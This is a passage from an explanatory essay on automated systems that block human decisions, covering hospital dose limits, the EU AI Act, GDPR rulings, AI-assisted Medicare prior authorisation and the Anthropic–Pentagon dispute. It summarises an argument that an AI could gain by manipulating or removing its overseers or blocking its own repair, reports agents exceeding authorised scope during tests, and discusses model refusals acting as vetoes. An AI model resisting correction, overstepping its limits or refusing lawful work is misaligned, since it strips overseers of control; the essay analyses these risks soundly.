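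These experiments used imaginary cases about advice, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments also measured what jurors might do, not whether fear of a jury affects what doctors do. The EDPS makes a general observation about human oversight, that operators may decide not to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right, but does not present this as a measured effect.

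Clinicians override medication alerts at high rates, which is strong evidence against a general fear of overriding. Dismissing an alert that everyone else dismisses carries little stigma, and the typical alert concerns a risk that rarely causes harm. Fear is more likely to matter when a system seldom intervenes, overrides are rare enough for managers to examine each one, and the harm would be severe. The bail judges who faced re-election seem to have felt a similar pressure. This is a problem for designers, because the narrow, accurate triggers that deserve to block orders are also the ones people will be most afraid to override when they are wrong.

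### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to the responsibility gap is that whoever adopts the trigger can accept responsibility for its blocks beforehand, including those they could not predict, so nobody has to search for a culprit after the patient's death. The hospital would announce that it treats every block as the hospital's own decision, and would pay compensation when one kills somebody.

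This would compensate the family, and a promise to pay gives the hospital a reason to look for false blocks. But being answerable also requires giving reasons, and European product law already separates liability from answerability. A directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the injured person to prove, a court can presume the defect when the claim is likely enough to be true. The family could then receive compensation even though nobody had explained the block. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "legal solutionism" to expect a change in liability rules to deal with every kind of responsibility gap.

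With a fixed limit, the person who accepts responsibility for a blocked order can also explain it. The head of the committee can say why the committee chose 3 mg and admit that it forgot about poisoning. With a learned trigger, she can explain why the hospital adopted the model, how it performed in tests and how many deaths she expected it to prevent, but perhaps not why it scored this order at 0.31.

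Medicine often justifies individual decisions by the general policy behind them. A doctor who prescribes a drug cannot explain why it gave one patient a fatal reaction, but she can defend the prescription by citing trials in which the drug saved far more people than it harmed. This defense is harder to make for a wrongly blocked order, because a doctor had considered the patient individually and made the right decision before the model blocked it. The hospital would need evidence that the model does better than its doctors on the kinds of order it blocks. It would also have to show that it could not reasonably have provided a faster override.

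The person who accepts responsibility also needs regular reports on false blocks and the power to change what triggers a block. An executive who signs for a model she can neither inspect nor adjust takes the blame for failures she can't control, just as a more junior employee would.

British finance has tried to attach responsibility to people who do have such power. Since 2016, banks have needed regulators' approval for their senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of their responsibilities. Parliament later extended these rules, known as the senior managers regime, to insurers and most other financial firms. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area if they can show that the manager did not do what someone in that position could reasonably have done to prevent it.

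Regulators have used this power after a technology failure. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and large numbers of them could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank had enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. He had to explain what he had checked before relying on the software, rather than every fault in it.

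That standard suits a learned trigger fairly well. A manager can say what tests she demanded, how often staff reviewed false blocks and who was on duty to override them, even if she cannot explain a single score. The regime still leaves a gap, because a manager who took every reasonable step escapes penalty, so nobody would be to blame for a model's undetectable mistake. Regulators have also fined only a few people under it. But it does prevent a firm from leaving a control with no particular person in charge, as seems to have happened with parts of Citigroup's monitoring in 2022.

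### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

European law deals with overrides more directly. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse the system's output "in any particular situation". They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

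A hard block can satisfy Article 14, which does not require that the doctor who placed the order be able to override it. A pharmacist can fill that role. A separate article obliges the organisation using the system to give the role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the atropine case, the unlawful part may therefore have been the night rota rather than the system's design.

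An absolute block is much harder to reconcile with the text, because nobody can reverse its output at the time. Its defenders could argue that the abilities have to be appropriate and proportionate, that oversight has to suit the risks and context, and that oversight's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If overrides of a particular block killed more people than the block's mistakes did, allowing them would defeat that aim. However, "in any particular situation" seems to mean the case at hand, and a committee that could change the rule a week later would be too late for a patient who needs the drug that night.

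A developer might also argue that a hospital can always switch the software off. This meets the requirement for a way to stop the system, but it would remove every other block in the hospital to release one drug. Article 14 also leaves open whether the software should let orders through or hold them once it has stopped. Letting them through could allow the next overdose, while holding them would block every order in the hospital. Which is safer depends on what else checks the orders.

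On the most plausible reading, an absolute block by a high-risk system is lawful only where a human override would be useless or more dangerous than the block, for example because there are only seconds to act. No court has had to decide this.

### Which blocks fall outside it

Article 14 covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. The European Commission stresses in its draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. Article 14 would cover the model that scored the order at 0.31, but almost certainly not the fixed limit of 3 mg. The Act therefore requires an override where reasons are hardest to obtain, but not for most of the blocks that hospitals and trading firms use today.

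A fixed limit may still come under medical device law. According to Garnier's summary of a 2017 case about French prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. Only the part of the software that does this counts as the device.

An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Simple devices that makers can certify themselves are exempt, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. An AI system that is only one component of a product can also be high-risk if its failure endangers people. This can include false blocks, because the European Commission's draft counts false positives as failures and lists a system that "prevents a protective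 response" among the dangers. A developer could not easily argue that software that withheld an antidote had failed safely. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

Much of finance falls outside the high-risk category. The Act lists models that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so Article 14 does not apply to a model that holds up suspicious payments. The list also omits limits on traders' orders and, on the European Commission's reading, systems that only handle health insurance claims.

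Whether an AI system used in infrastructure counts as high-risk often depends on whether it can act by itself. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming power cut and leaves the operators to respond. It is not high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself and is only one precaution among several. A system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk. So is one that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down parts of a grid, even though people make those decisions, so the distinction is not perfectly clear. A system that could block an operator's command would probably count as high-risk if its failure endangered people.

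Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft, trains and cars, which are on a separate list. Lawmakers have to write similar requirements into the rules for each sector. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a 2026 amendment moved machinery to this list. The amendment also clarified that software that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety.

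### When the duty begins

Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026 or August 2027 for the systems it does cover, but the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

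High-risk systems that were on the market before the cut-off date come under the AI Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change. A hospital could therefore keep using a learned block for years after 2028 without the Act requiring an override.

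### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both fixed rules and learned models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. An organisation can use health data for these automated decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

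If the block on the atropine was a decision about the farm worker, it seems to break this rule, because no person took part in it, it used his health data, and he was in no condition to consent. It is unclear whether a court would treat the block as a decision about him or as a check on his doctor. Blocking a $444bn basket of shares does not raise this question, because it is not a decision about any individual.

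Organisations could once easily avoid Article 22 by having a person confirm what the machine had produced. The Court of Justice limited this workaround in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a figure and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have no duty to say.

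This gives the de facto veto a legal meaning. If a pharmacist reviews every order the model blocks but upholds nearly every block because of the score, the score might count as the decision under the court's reasoning, even though a person signed it. The EDPS similarly recommends, without claiming to interpret the law, that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when operators rely heavily on its suggestions. Its example is a tool that Durham police used to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers often followed the tool's ratings, although the final decision was theirs.

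The ruling concerned contracts, and the court did not define how strongly a person must rely on an automated score before the score itself counts as the decision. It is therefore unclear from the judgment whether the bail officers described earlier recommended departing from their algorithm often enough for the decision to count as theirs. The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR, and Britain has relaxed its own version of Article 22 while keeping stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

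An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Giving her the formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A hospital could give this kind of explanation even for a learned trigger. It might find, for instance, that the score would have been 0.12 instead of 0.31 if the order had listed the diagnosis as poisoning, and the doctors would then know what to enter next time. However, the GDPR does not protect the data of the dead, so the farm worker's family would probably have to seek the explanation through an inquest or a lawsuit.

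## How a power to block can become a power to rule

The law on automated decisions mostly deals with individual cases, such as a blocked order or a refused loan. But a system that can veto thousands of decisions can also change what people try to do, even if it never proposes anything.

Suppose a railway operator wants to run 10 extra trains an hour and now runs none. A machine can block any new timetable but cannot write one. Its designers have scored timetables so that 4 extra trains is best and the score falls equally for each train above or below that number. The machine blocks any timetable that scores worse than the present one. Since 0 and 8 are equally far from 4, it accepts anything up to 8, and the operator proposes 8. If the designers had made 1 the best number, the operator could get only 2, so lowering the best-scoring number by three trains would have lowered the result by six.

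In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding a veto player can shrink the range of changes that everyone accepts but never enlarge it. The players' aims matter more than their number. If a machine whose ideal is a small change already has a veto, giving one to a second machine whose ideal is a larger change in the same direction makes no difference, because the second accepts everything the first lets through.

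The table compares this veto with the reverse arrangement, in which the machine proposes a timetable and the operator can only accept it or keep the current one.

| Machine's ideal | Extra trains if the machine can only block | Extra trains if the machine proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |

The operator does better in every row when the machine can only block, so Montesquieu was right to treat the power to prevent as the milder one. But how much a machine rules depends on its aims as well as its formal powers. A strict machine that can only block leaves the operator with 2 trains, while a moderate one that writes the timetable leaves 4.

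The result also depends on what happens if nobody acts. If a breakdown has cut the service by six trains, the present state is −6, and even the machine with an ideal of 1 accepts anything up to 8, because 8 is as far from 1 as −6 is. A fixed dose limit doesn't change with the consequences of doing nothing. The 3 mg limit on atropine applied equally to a dying man and a patient who could wait.

When someone has to act, a system that blocks every option but one decides what they do. If a patient with sepsis needs one of five antibiotics and the software blocks four, the software has in effect prescribed the fifth. The doctor cannot leave the patient untreated, whereas a trader whose software blocks four trades out of five can still decide not to trade.

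### A widening scope

ISMP asks only for narrow rules, each of which may do little harm. Suppose a hospital adds fifty of them over ten years, and each blocks 0.1 per cent of sound orders. If the rules' errors are largely unrelated, together they block nearly 5 per cent of sound orders, as many as the broad trigger in the earlier example. Fifty rules also catch more harmful orders, so the full set may still be worthwhile, but a committee that approves rules one at a time may never check whether it is. If the trigger is a learned model, its scope can widen without a vote when engineers retrain it.

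A strong case for one rule can also help rules with weaker justifications get adopted. In January 2026 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. Under the pilot, in six states, private companies now use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment.

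Skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds, are the best argument for the pilot. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites research by KFF, a health policy organisation, which found that average spending on them rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83 per cent of spending on the treatments in the pilot, which also include steroid injections for back pain. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) reports that Medicare could extend the pilot to more treatments and states if it judges the pilot successful.

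### Proposing only what will pass

An operator who knows the machine's limit proposes 8 trains, so the machine never blocks anything. A log without blocks may therefore mean either that the machine has no influence or that everyone already adjusts their proposals to its limit.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states in the WISeR pilot with the rest of the country, before the pilot and during its first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0 per cent, or about 110 visits per state per month, and the other treatments by 19.5 per cent. The declines include treatments that a reviewer refused and treatments that nobody requested. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary.

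CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to his clinic for injections. The clinic asked him to come back once more to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. If he gives up the injections, spending will fall even though no one refused him treatment. Medicare says it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, but a patient's willingness to make another long drive is a poor test of whether his care is appropriate.

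### Insurers' algorithms

If a patient cannot afford a treatment, an insurer's refusal to pay for it has much the same effect as forbidding it. For the doctor, the refusal is a hard block, and overriding it means appealing to the insurer.

People often disagree about whether the software holds this veto. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months using a matching system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. If the figures are right, the doctors who signed the refusals could hardly have made the decisions themselves.

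Patients sued UnitedHealth the same year over a tool that predicts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that those who did won more than 90 per cent of the time. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The error rate across all refusals could be far below 90 per cent and still be unacceptable. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract go forward and dismissed most of the others.

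Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* also describes a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, which found that predictive technology could increase automatic refusals of costly care after a hospital stay. The subcommittee said its data suggested that private Medicare insurers were replacing medical judgement with a financial calculation.

In the train example, the machine's ideal came from its designers. In WISeR, the companies that run the software receive a share of the savings from refused claims, although Medicare says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. Whether the penalty corrects the incentive depends on how often patients appeal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands and loses $400 for each one that a patient overturns. If patients overturn one wrong refusal in ten, the company averages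 $50 from each wrong refusal. It loses money only if they overturn more than one in five. Below that rate, the company could profit at the patients' expense even if the software followed its instructions perfectly.

Medicare says that AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment and that a licensed clinician must recommend any refusal. One of the companies, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, nevertheless calls the arrangement "veto power over care". It cites an official estimate that Cohere Health approved only 62 per cent of requests in Texas at the first attempt. That figure alone does not show whether software, clinicians or missing paperwork held up the rest. A doctor who skips prior authorisation faces a review before payment,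 so the patient may be billed for treatment already received.

Some delays had simpler causes. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing Medicare's administrators. Within three months, the administrators had asked at least four of the six companies for information or correction plans over problems that included slow responses and technical failures. Even when a pilot is small, late answers can block treatment as effectively as wrong ones. Members of Congress have introduced resolutions to repeal the pilot, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

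Several states have tried to stop software from vetoing medical care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health plans and insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's history and circumstances. Texas, Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws in 2025. California's law permits automatic approval, which is sensible because an approval leaves the doctor's decision in place.

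Such laws have a weakness because reviewers can easily sign a refusal without considering it, and a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal in effect gives the software a veto. A state regulator could apply a test like the one in the SCHUFA ruling by checking how long reviewers take and how often they reject the software's recommendation.

### Vetoes over the system's own correction

People can still escape an absolute block by changing the rule or removing the system, unless the veto also covers those decisions. A veto could come to cover them by accident, even if the software has no goal of keeping itself running. Suppose software can block any command that raises the risk of a power cut, and engineers want to switch it off for repairs. It would block that command too, because by its own measure the grid is at greater risk without its protection.

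*The Veto Variable*, a preprint by Aaron Kingsley Clark, argues that some systems would also have a reason to weaken human control. Clark considers a capable system that pursues a goal and gives no weight to people's corrections. If people override it with probability *v* and each override sets it back by an average of *L*, its expected loss from overrides is *v* × *L*. The system therefore gains if people become less likely to intervene, and this holds for almost any goal that takes time.

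A gain of this kind does not yet make resistance worthwhile. Clark compares accepting the risk with becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers and removing them. Let *q* be the chance that such an attempt succeeds, *g* what success recovers, *c* the cost of trying, *r* the chance of provoking an override that would not otherwise have happened, and *D* the loss from that override. The net gain from the attempt is:

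*q* × *g* − *c* − *r* × (*D* − *v* × *L*)

With invented figures of 10 per cent for *v* and 50 for *L*, the system loses 5 points under human control. Suppose an attempt to influence the overseers has an even chance of recovering 3 points, uses up half a point and leads to a loss of 60 if it provokes an override. If *r* is the chance of provoking one, the net gain is 1 − 55*r*, so the attempt is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 1.8 per cent. Close monitoring can therefore remove the incentive to act even if the system would still be better off without an override.

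Good intentions would not necessarily remove this risk. A system that aims at human welfare has no reason to eliminate the people it serves, but it might still manipulate the few regulators and engineers who can override it. If its goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, manipulating a handful of overseers may barely reduce the total. The reduction is much larger if the goal counts people's control over their own government as part of their welfare. Clark also distinguishes earned trust, where overseers intervene less because they have watched the system accurately and found it reliable, from capture, where they intervene less because the system has distorted what they see. The two can look the same from outside, as with the radiologists who came to reject fewer AI findings.

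The argument depends heavily on assuming that the system sees no value in being corrected. If it expects people to catch its mistakes, an override may help it, giving it a reason to keep them alert. Clark accepts this, and also accepts that the argument shows the direction of an incentive but not its size. Whether trained systems have such settled goals is contested. The argument applies to few of the vetoes in use today, since a fixed rule such as a dose limit pursues no goal. It is still a good reason not to give a learned system a veto over decisions about its own repair, because the system could then block repairs without the effort and risk of influencing anyone.

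Reports from 2026 show that advanced models sometimes cross the limits people set for them. In September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In August METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

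These incidents support only part of Clark's argument. They are direct evidence against trusting a model to respect the limits of its own veto, because a breach harms anyone relying on the limit, whatever the cause. They are weak evidence about why a model might exceed those limits. An agent that breaks a limit to do better on a test has not shown that it wants to escape human control, and a failure to stay in scope may reflect poor training more than a settled goal.

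### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government accused Anthropic, an AI company, of seeking a veto over the military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

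On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth also said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets his department exclude a company from certain contracts.

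The Pentagon's argument is about who has the right to decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the armed forces, but the public has no vote on a company's terms of service. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a tool will be available. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A private firm would then control the override during a military operation, and the person able to grant it might be on another call, as happened in the atropine case.

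Anthropic said that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions and was describing what its product could safely do. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

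The argument from reliability is strongest for weapons, because a manufacturer may know better than its customer how a product fails. It applies only partly to surveillance. A software company has no special authority on the political question of whether the law protects Americans well enough, though it may still decline to sell its product for a purpose it opposes. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for it to choose another supplier, which both sides agreed it could do, but does not by itself justify stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

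### A contract and a model's refusal

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, not machine vetoes, and the district court found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. The company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the contract would not have stopped the software from responding, and Anthropic could only have objected afterwards.

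When a model itself refuses a request, the refusal takes effect immediately. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An agency can read a contract before signing it and dispute its meaning in court, but it cannot get a complete list of what a trained model will refuse. The more an organisation depends on one model, the closer its refusals come to being vetoes.

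The two courts that have ruled on the dispute weighed this power differently. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin held in the California case that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policies, and noted that the department tests each new model before using it.

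On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2–1 to uphold another designation, made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would add more restrictions, whatever its motives. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), they relied on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates, and on past refusals that the company had since resolved. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement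 of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

The majority's concern about training is reasonable, since whoever trains a model can shape its refusals, and tests before delivery may not reveal them all. But this applies to every supplier. If the power to build in refusals makes a company a risk, the government can exclude any company whose safeguards it dislikes. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made a similar objection in a court filing.

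On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, while the rest of the federal government can still use Claude.

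### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. If software replaces the officers, clerks and police who might refuse an order, a ruler no longer needs their consent. This is the best argument for having AI systems check people in power, because the check that human refusal provides would otherwise be lost.

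In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve that person. They call this law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) compares these systems to human agents. An employee has to obey the law whatever the employer orders, which stops employers from profiting by having others break the law for them. Software built only to obey orders would remove that protection.

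Law-following AI would not have settled the Pentagon dispute. A model that refused only illegal orders would be compatible with "all lawful uses", so it would give the department most of what it asked for. It would not satisfy Anthropic where the company thinks the law is out of date. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the more general point that an act that is harmless when one person does it may be harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software.

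A more basic objection is that a model has no legitimate authority to decide whether an order is lawful. Officials often disagree about this, and in a democracy courts settle the matter. A model that refuses an order acts before a court has ruled, and its refusal depends on training by a company or ministry that nobody chose as a judge. If it wrongly refuses a lawful order, an unelected supplier has blocked an elected government. A government that expects refusals may propose only the policies its software will carry out.

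Supporters can reply that legislators wrote the law, so the machine would be enforcing the public's decisions. That reply works for clear cases, such as an order to shoot peaceful protesters, but in unclear ones whoever interprets the law has real power. Limiting refusals to plainly unlawful orders, as many armed forces do for soldiers, leaves less room for interpretation, but a ruler could still proceed by steps that are each arguably lawful.

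An AI's refusal to carry out a government's order is a weak check while people can still do the job, because a ruler can turn to them instead. Once those people are gone, the refusal becomes close to an absolute block. It then gives the most protection, but wrongly refusing a lawful order also does the most damage to legitimate government. This weakens another reply, that a refusal enacts nothing and a government can always find a person to do the job, because the case for law-following AI rests on the prospect that such people will be gone.

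Copies of one AI model also refuse orders less independently than people do. Suppose each of 50 officers has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order. The chance that they all obey is only about one in 200. If 50 copies of one model share a single 10 per cent chance of refusing, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all obey. A ruler who can retrain the model may make every copy obey at once, but would have to persuade the officers individually. Whoever controls the training therefore holds much of the power that refusal was meant to check. Using models from several suppliers would help only if their errors and their owners were independent.

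## Designs that keep a human decision-maker answerable

Constitutions that give someone a veto usually limit it so that the people who answer for a decision can still carry it out if they insist. Britain, the United States and Canada do this in different ways, and their methods suggest how to limit an AI system's veto.

### Limited vetoes in constitutions

An AI system could be allowed to hold a human decision for a fixed time, after which the decision would go through if the person still wanted it. The person would remain answerable, having in effect made the decision twice. The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, has a similar power. It could reject any bill until 1911, but under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 it can only delay most of them. If the elected House of Commons passes a bill in two successive sessions, over at least a year, the bill can become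 law without the Lords' consent. For bills that deal only with tax and spending, the delay is a month.

The House of Lords kept an absolute veto over bills that would extend a Parliament beyond five years. Without that veto, a Commons majority could postpone an election that might remove it from power. By the same reasoning, an absolute block is easiest to defend when it protects people's ability to correct mistakes later. For example, software could prevent anyone from deleting the record of its blocks and overrides.

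The president of the United States can veto a bill by returning it to Congress with objections, but the bill still becomes law if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again. Congress must record the president's objections and each member's vote, so both sides have to answer for what they did. A hospital could similarly require two senior doctors to agree before releasing an order that its software had blocked, and record the software's reason beside their names.

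The danger is making overrides too difficult. Congress has overridden only about 7 per cent of the presidential vetoes it could vote on. It gets no vote on a pocket veto, which happens when Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to sign a bill are up and the president leaves it unsigned. Similarly, if overriding an AI system's block takes two senior doctors, no one can override it at night when the hospital has only one on duty.

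Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a senior British court can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but the act stays in force until Parliament changes it. In December 2004 Britain's highest court made such a declaration about the detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects. Parliament replaced the law the following March, and several of the men stayed in custody until then. An AI system with the equivalent power would let a decision take effect but send an objection to someone who has to reply, such as the chief pharmacist. This would suit harm that builds up slowly, such as that from an unnecessarily long course of antibiotics, but it would not prevent a fatal overdose.

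Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets a legislature declare expressly that a law applies despite certain rights, which limits the courts' power to strike it down. The declaration expires after at most five years unless the legislature renews it. Canada holds elections at least every five years, so voters can replace the legislators before a renewal. A person overriding a machine could likewise name the block being set aside, and the override could expire at a fixed time. For example, after a mass poisoning, an emergency department could suspend its limit on atropine for 24 hours, after which the limit would return automatically.

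### Five tiers

Hospitals, banks and trading firms already use most of the measures in the table below, which gives the conditions that would justify each one.

| Tier | Can people undo the harm? | Cost of delay | Safe state needed | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes, or a later check will probably catch it | May be high | None | May be low, but not so low that people stop reading |
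| Override with a written reason | Partly | Low for a minute or so | For about a minute | High enough that overriding does not become a habit |
| Override by a second person | Only with difficulty | Low until that person can respond | Until that person can respond | May be modest if the second person can tell false blocks from correct ones |
| Timed hold | No, but time will probably expose a mistake | Known and limited | For the whole hold | May be modest if the hold is short |
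| Absolute block | No, and the harm is severe | Close to nothing for almost everyone | For as long as the block lasts | Hardly any false blocks, and better results than with an override |

The tiers are ordered only roughly from weak to strong. Nobody can release a timed hold early, but it ends without anyone's permission, so a five-minute hold may be less restrictive than requiring an approval that takes an hour to get.

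The right length for a hold depends on how quickly people find mistakes. Suppose 15 per cent of a trigger's blocks are correct, as in the earlier example, and in 80 per cent of those cases somebody finds the mistake within an hour. An hour's hold is then worthwhile if preventing a mistake is worth more than about seven times the harm of an hour's delay. If people would find only another 10 per cent of the mistakes in a second hour, extending the hold is worthwhile only if preventing a mistake is worth more than about 57 times that harm.

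Accuracy in the table means accuracy on the decisions the trigger will be used on, measured by running it silently or by reviewing overrides. A learned trigger should therefore begin as a warning and move to a stronger tier only when its record justifies it. After retraining, it should return to being a warning until engineers have measured the new version. Few learned triggers would qualify for an absolute block, and Article 14 of the AI Act would rarely allow one in a high-risk system anyway.

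### One order and one trade

Two invented cases show how the choice of tier works out. In the hospital case, a doctor admits a woman with arthritis on a Friday evening and mistakenly orders 10 mg of methotrexate daily instead of weekly. The first dose is due at 8 a.m. The software applies the fixed rule against daily methotrexate.

In the trading case, the person is right. At 4.05 p.m. a client tells a trader in London to sell $5bn of shares in the closing auction, which begins at 4.30. The firm's software blocks any sale above $4bn. If the order misses the auction and prices fall by 1 per cent overnight, the client loses $50m.

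| Tier | The methotrexate order | The share sale | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The doctor may dismiss it in a second | The trader dismisses it and sells in time | The doctor; the trader |
| Written reason | The doctor has half a minute to notice, but may type "usual dose" | The trader enters the client's instruction within a minute | The same people, with their reasons on record |
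| Second person | A pharmacist asks what the drug is for and refuses it within ten minutes | A risk manager checks with the client and releases the sale by 4.20 | The pharmacist and risk manager for their own decisions, as well as the doctor and trader |
| Hold of 30 minutes | The order goes through at the end unless someone has noticed the mistake | The sale misses the auction | Whoever chose the length of the hold, as well as the doctor |
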